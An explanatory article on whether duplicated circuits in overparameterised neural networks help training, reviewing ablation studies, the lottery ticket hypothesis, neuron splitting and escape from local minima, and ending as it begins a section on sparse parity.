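# Redundant circuits in overparameterised neural networks: do duplicated strategies help training search, and can diversity be induced?

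## What a redundant circuit is and what is in dispute

A circuit is a set of units and connections in a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Two circuits in the same network are redundant when they do the same job, so removing one does little harm to the network's performance. Overparameterised networks, which have far more parameters than their task needs, often contain such duplicates. Researchers have not settled whether the duplicates help training find good solutions or just take up capacity that training might have used to find better ones. The answer bears on why large networks work as well as they do.

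### Units, loss and surplus size

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Units sit in layers, and the width of a layer is the number of units in it. The weights are the network's parameters. They start out random, with a number called the seed fixing the draw, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the right ones. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way.

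Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it stalls at any critical point, a setting of the weights where the slope is zero in every direction. Some critical points are local minima, where every small step raises the loss, even though the loss may be much lower elsewhere. Others are saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Descent can leave a saddle, but it may take a long time.

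"Overparameterised" has two meanings, and people arguing about redundancy tend to switch between them. In statistics, it means having more parameters than data points. MIT News' *Demystifying the world of deep networks* recounts that introductory courses warn against this because a model with that much freedom fits the noise in its data and then fails on new cases. The other meaning is having more units than the task requires. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) counts as surplus every unit beyond the smallest width that can bring the loss to zero. A network can have surplus units for a task and still have far fewer parameters than training examples.

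When parameters outnumber data, many settings of the weights fit the training examples perfectly. Some of these solutions generalise, giving right answers on unseen data too, while others only memorise the training answers. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a toy network that fitted 11 training examples while a deliberately "poisoned" loss made it fail on five test examples. This raises the question of why ordinary training seldom ends in such a bad solution.

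### The forum proposal

One suggestion comes from a short comment on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*. It is uncertain who wrote the comment and exactly when, but the post probably dates from no later than 18 September 2023, when another post linked to the discussion. The post concerns grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising, in a network that learns addition on a clock face. It argues that the general method starts to form almost as soon as training begins, alongside the memorised answers, but has little effect on the output for a long time.

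The commenter thought this was probably why large networks work at all. A bigger network apparently needs its extra weights "to explore multiple hypotheses in parallel", although one would expect it to use them for memorising. A hypothesis here is a candidate rule for the task that some part of the network has begun to implement. The commenter then guessed that this leaves many redundant circuits with the same strategy, and wondered whether one could find the duplicates and randomise them so that the network would try more varied strategies.

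That is the whole proposal, and it came with no experiment, but the idea behind it is common. Another participant in the thread described an untrained network as a collection of random subnetworks, which training strengthens or weakens according to what they contribute. This is closely related to the lottery ticket conjecture (the untested claim that large networks train well because they contain more subnetworks with lucky starting weights). Rohin Shah of DeepMind, answering questions from the software company Arize AI about research on grokking, said that work has a core assumption that one network can learn several ways of reaching low loss in parallel. *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, provides direct evidence of this for clock arithmetic. It found that small changes to the set-up lead to different algorithms, and sometimes to several running side by side in one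 network. A network can therefore learn several methods at once, but this does not show that large networks succeed because they do so.

### Finding a circuit by removing it

Researchers mostly identify circuits by ablation, which means silencing part of the network to see what it contributed. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) distinguishes between ablating a part by setting its signal to zero, by replacing the signal with an average over many inputs, and by replacing it with the signal from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing and swapping in other signals led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A redundant circuit is one whose removal has little effect on performance, so whether a circuit counts as redundant can depend on how the experimenter removes it.

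If a circuit can produce a behaviour on its own but the behaviour doesn't depend on it, that is one of the clearest signs of redundancy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity in a small language model on 16 story prompts. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. Removing a circuit of 20 neurons cut that probability at least fivefold on 11 of the prompts. The cut was smaller on the other five, and for some prompts much of the probability remained even though the removed circuit could produce it on its own.

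Searches don't always find a redundant circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living things from non-living ones, reran the same search on what remained, and recovered almost nothing in any of four models. The second search would probably have found a compact backup, but it could have missed one spread thinly over many connections.

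### Three kinds of sameness

"The same job" covers at least three situations, and randomising the duplicates would do something different in each.

The simplest redundant circuit is a pair of units with the same incoming weights. If a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a is replaced with two units that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights ga and (1 − g)a, the network computes exactly the same function for any value of g, because the two contributions add up to the original one. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) builds on an older theorem that, in a network with one hidden layer, this operation turns every critical point of the smaller network into a line of critical points with equal loss in the network with one more unit. The stability of each point on the line depends on g. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights,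 gradient descent computes the same update for both, so they remain copies until noise or outside intervention makes them differ.

In other cases, the duplicates share a strategy but differ in their settings. The standard example is modular addition, where a network can run one method at several frequencies. Networks can also reach the same right answers by different methods. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares networks trained on one task to students who all solve a problem correctly, some by algebra, some by geometry and some from memory. Circuits with different connections may still use the same method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying only how common the input words were. The circuits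 had different connections, but connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and the internal signals were interchangeable. As a check, the same tests did detect a difference in small networks built to follow two separate rules. Establishing whether two circuits are duplicates therefore requires testing whether their parts can be swapped, as well as comparing their connections.

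Other redundant parts are backups, which do little until another part fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a known example in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, three attention heads (components that move information between words) help the model supply "Mary". The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

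Tests that examine components one at a time in the intact network cannot distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much each head's importance grows once the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a random backup head above a random non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best one-at-a-time score they tried.

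Joint removal can also mislead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed internal features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity, and found that removing pairs had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each feature alone, while removing triples had 0.59 times. The study interprets the shortfall as redundancy. That interpretation is doubtful if redundancy means that one copy can be removed with little loss, since spare copies should push the figure above 1, as they did in GPT-2 small. A chain of parts that must all work would also give a figure below 1, because once one link is broken, breaking another adds little damage.

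These distinctions matter for the forum proposal because the effect of randomising a component depends on the kind of redundancy. Randomising one of two identical units does no harm if the other takes over its outgoing weight. Randomising one of several circuits that share a strategy may remove a setting that the answer depends on. Randomising a backup leaves ordinary performance unchanged but makes the network more fragile, which would only become apparent if another component were damaged.

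### What would count as evidence

The comment treats three claims as one, though some could be true and others false: that duplicates exist, that they (or the extra width that produces them) help training find a solution that generalises, and that making them differ would improve the result.

Whether redundant circuits exist is the easiest question to test. Researchers can remove each suspected duplicate alone, then all of them together, and swap their internal signals to see whether they use the same strategy. There is plenty of less direct evidence. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites work in which keeping only a random subset of a layer's neurons hardly reduced accuracy. That result shows that information is spread over many units, but not that two circuits can each do the whole job.

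One can test whether size helps the search by training networks of several widths from many seeds and counting how often each width fails. A falling failure rate would support the claim that width helps, but it wouldn't show that duplicates do, because width can help in other ways. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* counts two kinds of region in weight space: regions of critical points inherited from smaller networks, where training may stall, and regions of perfect solutions. The inherited regions are more numerous when the network has a few surplus units, but the perfect-solution regions outnumber them when it has a great many. This gives a reason for width to matter that doesn't involve competing hypotheses, although the counts aren't probabilities of landing in each kind of region. A cleaner experiment would hold the width fixed and vary only how many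 units start out different from one another.

Duplicates may hinder training. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) points out that extra size makes training easier when it gives the network more ways to fit the data, but units that have collapsed into copies reduce what the network can effectively represent and make training harder. The paper recommends reducing this degeneracy, but adds that degeneracy may help generalisation once training performance levels off. *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures* (2020), on the evolution of brains, is more hopeful about duplication. It notes that after a gene duplicates, one copy can keep the old function while the other drifts and sometimes acquires a new one. The paper applies this idea to neurons as a thought experiment, which gives a reason to try the intervention but no evidence that it works.

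Testing induced diversity requires re-initialising the duplicates, which means giving them new random weights, and measuring the result on unseen data. The experimenter then compares that result with untouched runs that had the same amount of computation, and with runs in which an equal number of randomly chosen units were re-initialised. If re-initialising random units works just as well, finding the duplicates contributed nothing.

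### Searching and averaging

Suppose a network's parts make separate attempts at a task, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. Three hundred exact copies amount to one attempt and fail 99% of the time. Thirty distinct attempts with ten copies of each all fail about 74% of the time, and making all the copies independent would reduce that to 5%. This is the strongest form of the argument for the forum proposal. The argument weakens quickly as success gets easier. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the 30 distinct attempts all fail only about 4% of the time, so making the copies independent would gain little.

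Averaging follows other arithmetic. Let n estimates of some quantity each have variance v, and let c be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

v(c + (1 − c)/n).

If the errors are independent (c = 0), averaging 300 estimates cuts the variance to v/300. If c is 0.5, the variance stays above v/2 however many estimates one adds, and if c is 1, the average is no better than a single estimate. The errors have to differ, but the estimates may all come from the same strategy, and usually should. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found groups of neurons in image classifiers that carry identical information plus independent noise. Ten such neurons count as one attempt in a search, but averaging them cuts the noise variance to a tenth, and randomising nine of them would lose that reduction.

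A search also needs a way to select the best candidate, because one right answer averaged with 299 wrong ones mostly disappears. *Neural Thickets* separates sampling from selection in a method for improving pretrained language models. The method samples many random settings of the weights, selects the best few, and combines their answers by vote. In ordinary training, gradient descent has to do the selecting, by strengthening whichever parts of the network lower the loss.

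All of this treats the attempts as separate, which is disputed. In the LessWrong thread, one participant objected that a network has only one setting of its weights at any moment, so it cannot be in several basins (the valleys of the loss landscape) at once; each new piece of circuitry moves the whole network somewhere else. The objection is right about the geometry, but parts of one network might still develop more or less independently, to a degree that depends on the training signal. Suppose the output is a sum of parts, f₁ + … + fₙ, the right answer is y, and the loss is the squared error. The update to each part is then proportional to the same remaining error, y − (f₁ + … + fₙ). Early on, if all the parts are small, this error is close to y and each part changes almost as it would alone. Once one part gets the answer right, the error shrinks for all of them and the others stop learning,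 even if they were developing a better solution. In deep networks the parts usually share earlier layers as well, so they are not fully independent even at the start.

Success is also not always a single event. Networks trained from different seeds often reach similar losses. In *kh's shortform*, the forum writer kh attributes this to the law of large numbers rather than to thorough search, since the total of very many small lucky and unlucky outcomes is much the same each time, even when far better weights exist that no run found. The calculation with 300 attempts fits best where a task has one rule that a network either finds or misses. For such tasks, it predicts that the logarithm of the failure rate will fall in a straight line as the number of independent attempts grows, which experiments can check.

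## Small networks trained to imitate a known network

To count how often training fails, researchers need a task on which failure is easy to recognise. They can create one by using a small network, the teacher, with known, fixed weights to generate outputs from random inputs. A second network, the student, starts from random weights and trains to produce the same outputs. If the student has at least as many hidden neurons as the teacher, some setting of its weights copies the teacher exactly and brings the loss to zero, so a run that settles at any higher loss has failed. With photographs or text, nobody knows the lowest loss a network of a given size can reach, so it is hard to tell a stuck run from a finished one.

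Wide students contain many duplicate neurons. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* describes 50 students with ten hidden neurons each that learned from a four-neuron teacher. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, which is effectively zero, and each of their 500 hidden neurons either copied a teacher neuron or had no net effect. Among the neurons with no net effect, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero, and 54 came in pairs with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights that cancelled. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data and a certain class of smooth activation functions (the function each neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs), all zero-loss solutions are of this kind.

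So there is no second strategy for a student of this kind to learn, because every perfect student consists of copies of the teacher's four neurons, plus some neurons that cancel each other out. Randomising the duplicates could at best make more runs reach that solution.

Extra width makes more training runs reach a perfect solution. In the same paper's comparison, five-neuron students of a four-neuron teacher found one from only some of 50 random starts, while 45-neuron students found one every time. Four neurons would have been enough, so the other 41 must have helped training find the solution, but how they helped is disputed.

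### From pruning to the lottery

The best-known explanation comes from research on pruning, the deletion of a trained network's least important weights. Pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights without hurting accuracy, but the remaining small networks usually learn badly when retrained from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they learn well when they start from the values their weights had before the large network was trained. Their procedure trains a large network, deletes the weights that ended up smallest, resets the rest to their initial values, and trains the smaller network alone. It then repeats the cycle, deleting a further share of the weights each round.

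They tried this on a network of about 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each round. With 21% of the weights left, the small network reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy on new digits peaked with 13.5% left, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network, and fell back to the full network's level with 3.6% left. The gains were larger in networks that classify the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the best small networks learned 2.5 to 3.5 times faster and were more than three percentage points more accurate.

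The starting weights mattered. When Frankle and Carbin pruned the digit network to 21% of its weights and gave the surviving connections new random starting values, learning took about 2.5 times as long and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets because their original random weights had been lucky. In larger networks, those original weights were often not enough, and later researchers had to reset the weights to values from shortly after the start of training.

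Readers often confuse two claims in that paper. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which the experiments support, says that a large random network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original weights, in no more training steps. The lottery ticket conjecture says that large networks train well because gradient descent "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", and a larger network has more such subsets to find. Frankle and Carbin called this conjecture untested. Their experiments trained subnetworks after removing the rest of the network, so they didn't test whether gradient descent finds and trains such subsets within the full network.

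Forum versions of the idea mostly concern the conjecture. A comment under *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey of the evidence posted on LessWrong, describes a large network as an ensemble of candidate circuits that gradient descent explores in parallel. The commenter adds that the candidates share intermediate computations, which makes the search exponentially faster than testing each circuit separately. This is close to the proposal about redundant circuits. But circuits that share computations are not separate attempts, so this faster search is less like a lottery.

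John Wentworth, a writer on the same forum, objected to the conjecture in 2021. A large random network may well contain a subnetwork that recognises dogs after pruning, Wentworth argued, but before pruning its neurons also receive signals from the rest of the network and don't respond to dogs at all, so there is no reason for gradient descent to strengthen them. On this view, pruning is a way of training, because it changes what the surviving neurons compute. There is good evidence that pruning can work this way. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* cites 2019 work by Zhou and colleagues in which deleting well-chosen weights from an untrained network brought it to 86% accuracy on handwritten digits, without changing the remaining weights.

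Wentworth proposed a different set of tickets. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. If training changes the weights by only a small amount Δ, then

f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x, θ₀),

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The functions one can reach by varying Δ in this formula form the network's tangent space. In Wentworth's picture these functions are the tickets: training discards those that don't fit the data and picks more or less at random among the rest.

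Vanessa Kosoy suggested testing this directly by solving the linear problem to find the best function in the tangent space, then comparing it with the result of ordinary training. The linear version tends to do worse, and a commenter under the survey post pointed to work in which it did substantially worse even for simple networks. The linear version also can't describe neurons that change what they respond to during training. Wentworth's objection to the conjecture is stronger than the proposed replacement.

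### Testing whether a network is a lottery

Taken literally, the lottery explanation requires that a network containing a winning ticket always succeeds, and that one ticket's outcome doesn't depend on the others. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, preprint, May 2026) tests both requirements. It also collects 40 quotations from papers, lecture slides and websites that use or encourage the explanation, including four from the original lottery ticket paper.

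For the first test, the researchers trained 100 four-neuron students on a four-neuron teacher with two inputs. Seven reached zero loss, so their starting weights were winning tickets by definition. The researchers then added a fifth neuron with random weights to each ticket and trained the whole network, repeating this with 30 different draws of the fifth neuron per ticket. About 65% of these runs succeeded, so starting with a winning ticket did not guarantee success.

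A single extra neuron can therefore make a winning ticket fail. A five-neuron student succeeds only if the ticket's four neurons find the solution and the fifth ends up somewhere harmless, for example with no net effect on the output. Students containing a ticket still succeeded more often than random four-neuron starts, which succeeded only 7% of the time, though some of that improvement may have come from the fifth neuron itself.

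The second experiment used a network with six convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Martinelli and colleagues found winning tickets by the usual pruning procedure, then restored a random half of the deleted connections. They chose the restored weights to make the ticket's first update point as nearly as possible opposite to the update it would make alone, then trained normally. Accuracy dropped for tickets of nearly every size. The smallest tickets were an exception, probably because the restored connections added so much capacity.

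Restoring the same connections with ordinary random weights did no harm and slightly improved accuracy on average. Martinelli and colleagues correctly reply that one counterexample refutes a general rule, but ordinary training starts from random weights, not weights chosen to do harm. In realistic networks, then, the rest of the network can keep a winning ticket from training well but usually doesn't. The four-neuron result is better evidence against the conjecture because the extra neuron was random.

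### What the lottery predicts about width

The lottery explanation also predicts how fast failures should disappear as a network gets wider. Let p be the probability that a four-neuron student fails. A student with m hidden neurons contains as many four-neuron subnetworks as there are ways to choose four neurons out of m:

N = m! / (4! (m − 4)!).

If one successful subnetwork is enough, the full network can fail only when all N would have failed on their own. If their outcomes are also independent, the probability of that is p multiplied by itself N times, so

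P(failure) ≤ p^N.

For widths of five, six and seven, N is 5, 15 and 35. Counting connections instead of neurons gives far larger numbers. Each neuron has two input connections and one output connection, so a five-neuron student has 15 connections, and there are 455 ways to choose 12 of them.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven. The failure rate fell with width, but far more slowly than either count predicts. They then tried two milder versions of the lottery. One counts only subnetworks that share no neurons, which gives a predicted failure rate of p^(m/4) if fractions of a subnetwork are allowed. In the other, each neuron independently finds a useful feature with probability s, and the student succeeds if at least four do. To match the four-neuron case, s must equal the fourth root of 1 − p. The table applies all three rules to a hypothetical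 task on which half of the four-neuron students fail.

| Hidden neurons | Four-neuron subnetworks | Failure rate if all subnetworks are independent | Failure rate if only non-overlapping subnetworks count | Failure rate if each neuron succeeds independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 42% | 18% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.003% | 35% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 35 | 0.000000003% | 30% | 1.5% |

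In the real experiment, the measured rates lay between the predictions of the two milder rules. This rules out the popular claim that a wide network benefits from an astronomical number of subnetworks, but not a modest parallel search in which the number of useful attempts grows roughly with the number of neurons. Four widths are too few to show how failures decline as width increases, and Martinelli and colleagues note that the decline may be slower than exponential.

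The derivation is wrong to multiply the probabilities, because the subnetworks don't fail independently. In a five-neuron student, any two four-neuron subnetworks share three neurons, so their outcomes are strongly dependent. The exact probability that all of them fail is p^N plus a correction for these dependencies, and the experiment indicates that the correction is much larger than p^N. Subnetworks that share no neurons also affect each other through the network's overall error. And since a winning ticket doesn't guarantee success, even the inequality P(failure) ≤ p^N is unjustified.

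None of this conflicts with the lottery ticket hypothesis. Pruning after training removes weights that have already shrunk towards zero, so it finds tickets whose surrounding weights happened to stop interfering with them, a condition the conjecture leaves out.

### How a copied neuron can open a way out

Martinelli and colleagues attribute the benefit of width to the shape of the loss landscape. An extra neuron adds directions in which the weights can move. At a point that was a local minimum for the smaller network, the loss may fall along one of these new directions, which they call an escape dimension. Their argument relies on the two-copy replacement from the previous section, which they call neuron splitting.

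Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output that is stuck at a critical point. One of its neurons has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and contributes aσ(w·x) to the output, where σ is the activation function. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on one training example (for squared error, twice the output minus the target), and let ⟨ ⟩ stand for the average over all examples. At a critical point, the slopes for both kinds of weight are zero:

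⟨e σ(w·x)⟩ = 0 and a⟨e σ′(w·x) x⟩ = 0.

Splitting this neuron into two copies with outgoing weights ga and (1 − g)a leaves the output, and therefore e, unchanged. The slope for each outgoing weight is still ⟨e σ(w·x)⟩, and the slopes for the copies' incoming weights are the original slope multiplied by g and 1 − g respectively. These slopes are all zero, so the larger network is stuck too.

To find the way out, move the copies apart. Change the first copy's incoming weights to w + (1 − g)u and the second's to w − gu, for some small u. To first order, the effects on the output cancel, because the first copy contributes g(1 − g) times some amount and the second contributes minus the same. The second-order effects add up, and the loss changes by about

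½ g(1 − g) Q(u), where Q(u) = a⟨e σ″(w·x)(u·x)²⟩.

If Q(u) is negative for some u, the loss falls when the copies separate in that direction, for any g between 0 and 1. If Q(u) is positive, the loss falls when g is below 0 or above 1, so the two copies have outgoing weights of opposite sign. Some split therefore turns the dead end into a saddle unless Q is zero for every u. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari worked out these cases in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and later work extended the result to deeper networks.

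However, if the starting point was a strict local minimum and Q(u) is positive for every nonzero u, all the splits with g between 0 and 1 remain local minima. In these splits, both copies push the output the same way, as one would expect of ordinary duplicates. Gradient descent has to move along the flat line of equivalent splits before it finds a way down. Extra neurons therefore turn some points on the line into saddles, but not all of them. According to Martinelli and colleagues, these lines almost always include some escape directions in realistic settings.

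The calculation also shows a weakness in Wentworth's alternative, which treats the functions in the tangent space as the tickets. When a neuron is first split, the two copies respond to small weight changes in the same way as the original, so the tangent space gains no new functions and, on this view, the network gains no new tickets. The escape appears only in the second-order term, which a linear approximation leaves out.

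### Three neurons against four

Martinelli and colleagues give an example of this escape. They trained a student with three hidden neurons on a four-neuron teacher, and it settled in a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then returned to the same starting weights, split the third neuron into two nearly equal halves, and trained the resulting four-neuron student. For a long time the two halves moved together and the loss followed almost the same curve as before. Progress slowed near the smaller network's final loss. The tiny difference between the halves then grew until they separated, and all four neurons reached the teacher's weights.

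The copies differed by about 10⁻¹⁵, and the result was similar when the researchers set the difference to zero, presumably because the computer's rounding errors separated the copies anyway. In exact arithmetic, identical copies would stay identical. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* also proves that neurons that start out different never become exactly identical in finite time if training moves continuously down the slope of the loss.

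The example illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't isolate the value of redundancy. Three neurons were too few to match the teacher, so the fourth added missing capacity as well as a way out. In a more relevant example from the same preprint, a student with four neurons, enough to match its four-neuron teacher, still got stuck. Splitting one neuron let it reach a lower loss, but it then stopped at another local minimum. Escaping a local minimum lowers the loss but doesn't necessarily lead to the best solution, and nobody can predict how many extra neurons a student will need.

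### Counting good and bad regions

Escape dimensions explain what happens at one stuck point. The region counts in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* describe the whole landscape. Suppose a network with r neurons has a critical point. A network with m neurons inherits one region from it for each way of assigning its m neurons to the r original roles so that every role is filled. The number of ways is

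G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, summed over i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of r.

Perfect solutions have more freedom, because some neurons can also cancel out. If u of the m neurons do so, there are C(m, u) ways to pick them, G(r, m − u) ways to assign the others, and some number h(u) of ways to arrange the u neurons into cancelling groups. The number of perfect-solution regions is therefore

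T(r, m) = G(r, m) + Σ C(m, u) G(r, m − u) h(u), summed over u from 1 to m − r.

Cancelling neurons don't usually create inherited critical points at higher losses. If the network still makes errors, a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero normally has a nonzero gradient, so the point isn't critical. As a result, perfect solutions come to outnumber inherited critical points as width grows.

For a four-neuron teacher, assuming a single critical point for each smaller width, the formulas give 24 perfect-solution regions and 51 inherited ones for a four-neuron student, 360 and 181 for a five-neuron student, and 3,720 and 603 for a six-neuron student. Perfect-solution regions begin to outnumber inherited ones later for larger teachers, and Martinelli and colleagues put this crossover at about 1.5 times the smallest sufficient width. At three or four times the smallest sufficient width, inherited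 regions are a tiny minority.

The count matches the general trend in experiments, but it poorly predicts how often training succeeds. Five-neuron students already have twice as many perfect regions as inherited ones, yet they failed from many random starts. Regions differ in size and in how strongly they attract or repel gradient descent, and there may be bad critical points unrelated to splitting.

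In a larger experiment, Martinelli and colleagues took a 30-neuron teacher that classifies handwritten digits and trained 50 students at each of several widths to imitate it. Slightly oversized students fell into two groups, a few with low loss and many with higher loss. As width increased, the low-loss group grew and the losses in the other group gradually fell. That gradual fall is what one would expect if stuck students were reaching better, though still imperfect, solutions. A lottery in which each ticket wins or loses outright would not explain why the higher-loss group improved.

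### What this means for randomising duplicates

If this account is right, a duplicate neuron can still help training. It computes nothing new, but separating the two copies can let the network escape a bad minimum. Deleting one as redundant could prevent that. Several research groups have deliberately split neurons as a training method.

Randomising the duplicate may be a better way to escape, however. If two neurons are copies and the loss is stuck above zero, we can add the second neuron's outgoing weight to the first, then give the second new random incoming weights v and an outgoing weight of zero. This leaves the network's output unchanged. The slope of the loss with respect to the new outgoing weight is ⟨e σ(v·x)⟩, which need not be zero for a random v. If it isn't, gradient descent can start lowering the loss at once. With two exact copies, there is no slope to follow, so training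 must wait for a small difference between them to grow.

This justifies the forum proposal, though more modestly than a wider search among strategies would. Randomising a copy at a stuck point replaces a slow, second-order escape with an immediate one. It doesn't help once the loss has reached zero, because e is then zero everywhere. It also doesn't guarantee a better final result, since the new neuron may lead the network to another poor minimum.

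### Plateaus and unseen data

Gradient descent can slow down on the plateau around a saddle, even when there is a way out, because the slopes there are small. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, treat movement from one saddle to the next as a general pattern, in which networks learn simple solutions first and more complex ones later. A plateau may therefore be a normal stage of learning, and randomising neurons at every plateau might interrupt it.

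The larger gap is that the theory explains why wide networks seldom get stuck in training, but not why the solutions they reach tend to generalise to unseen data. Martinelli and colleagues say that they address only whether a network can be trained. Their first experiment had 30,000 noise-free examples with only two inputs each, so a student that matched the teacher on all of them had almost certainly learned the right function. When examples are scarce or noisy, an escape dimension can lead the student to memorise answers instead of learning a general rule, since both lower the training loss.

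### Tickets that compete for the same neurons

To study what a winning ticket contains, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small networks on logical formulas. A formula is true if all four variables in at least one of its clauses are true. After training, a neuron that pushes the output towards "true" typically has positive weights for all four variables of a clause it detects, while one that pushes it towards "false" typically has one positive weight and three negative ones. Since the right patterns are known, one can count how many of the four signs are wrong for each pairing of a neuron with a clause in the untrained network.

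Their experiments support Wentworth's view that pruning does some of the training. In one run, they kept the 25% of first-layer weights that had grown largest, reset them to their untrained values, and deleted the rest. The deletion created many correct patterns, and the network was 85.6% accurate before any retraining. Retraining raised its accuracy to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% for the full network.

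They also compared networks with equal numbers of first-layer weights. A network with a fully connected first layer of 16 neurons, which has 256 weights, was 70.7% accurate. Spreading 256 weights at random over 32 neurons raised accuracy to 73.6%, so extra neurons helped even without extra weights. Choosing the 256 weights by first training the full 32-neuron network, then resetting them to their starting values, raised accuracy about as much again, to 76.7%. The full network, with twice as many weights, reached 77.1%.

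In both kinds of sparse network, about 37% of all pairings started with at most one wrong sign, so the chosen connections did not create more nearly correct patterns overall. But among the pairings that became final patterns, 69% had at most one wrong sign at the start in the networks with chosen connections, compared with 55% in those with random connections. This fits the idea that training develops patterns that start out nearly correct.

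But the candidates weren't independent. Training often dropped a promising pattern when the same neuron carried many others, and retraining sometimes rebuilt a pattern on a neuron that carried fewer. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore define a ticket as a set of starting patterns that are close to useful ones and compatible with each other. This is better than defining it as a lucky set of weights, but it applies to small networks that compute logical formulas, and they don't claim to explain tickets in general.

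### A race between neurons

The most direct defence of parallel search replaces subnetworks with single neurons. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analyses a network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes. Early in training, the data give each neuron a target direction for its incoming weights. Let δ be the angle between the neuron's weights and that direction, and measure the neuron's strength by the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights. While the loss is still high, strength grows in proportion to

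e^(kt cos δ),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, t is time, and k combines the learning rate with the strength of the training signal. A small head start therefore becomes large. If two equally strong neurons start at angles of 20° and 60°, the first is about 80 times stronger by the time kt reaches 10.

The strongest neurons then reduce the error, which shrinks the updates for others moving toward the same direction. Neurons that get there late stay weak and can be pruned. Some neurons end up pointing in almost the same direction and become duplicates. Pinson trained 250 neurons to separate pictures of aeroplanes and cats from pictures of cars and birds, using 200 images and very small starting weights. Merging the nearly parallel neurons left 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With more usual starting weights, merging did affect the loss, so this kind of duplication depends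 on the starting weights.

Martinelli and colleagues reply that the race relies on special conditions. The formula assumes that the starting weights are very small and that the set of examples activating each neuron stays fixed. It also treats single neurons as tickets, whereas the original conjecture was about whole subnetworks. Pinson argues that treating the set as fixed is a reasonable approximation for similar neurons just before the loss drops, but acknowledges that the winners aren't always predictable. Different groups of neurons learn at different speeds, and target directions can shift once the loss starts to fall, which may let a slow neuron catch up.

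The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Width can provide more starting directions early in training and more ways out of a dead end later. The measured failure rates fell faster than the non-overlapping rule predicts but more slowly than the independent-neuron rule predicts, which is consistent with both effects. A race should matter most when a single neuron can pick up a useful signal by itself, as the lucky neurons in parity learning do.

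## Sparse parity: when extra width works as a parallel search

Sparse parity is a puzzle about a light and a row of n switches. Only k of the switches are live. Flipping a live switch always changes the light, whatever the other switches are doing, and flipping any of the rest does nothing. A learner sees random settings of the whole row, each with the resulting state of the light, and has to work out which k switches are live. If each switch xᵢ counts as +1 or −1, and so does the light y, then

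y = ∏ xᵢ, multiplied over all i in S,

where S is the set of live switches.

A partly correct guess predicts the light no better than a guess with no live switches. Suppose switches 1, 2, 3 and 4 are live and the learner guesses 1, 2, 3 and 9. The guess agrees with the light whenever x₄ and x₉ are equal, which happens exactly half the time. Only the complete set does better, so the learner can't use accuracy to find the live switches one at a time.

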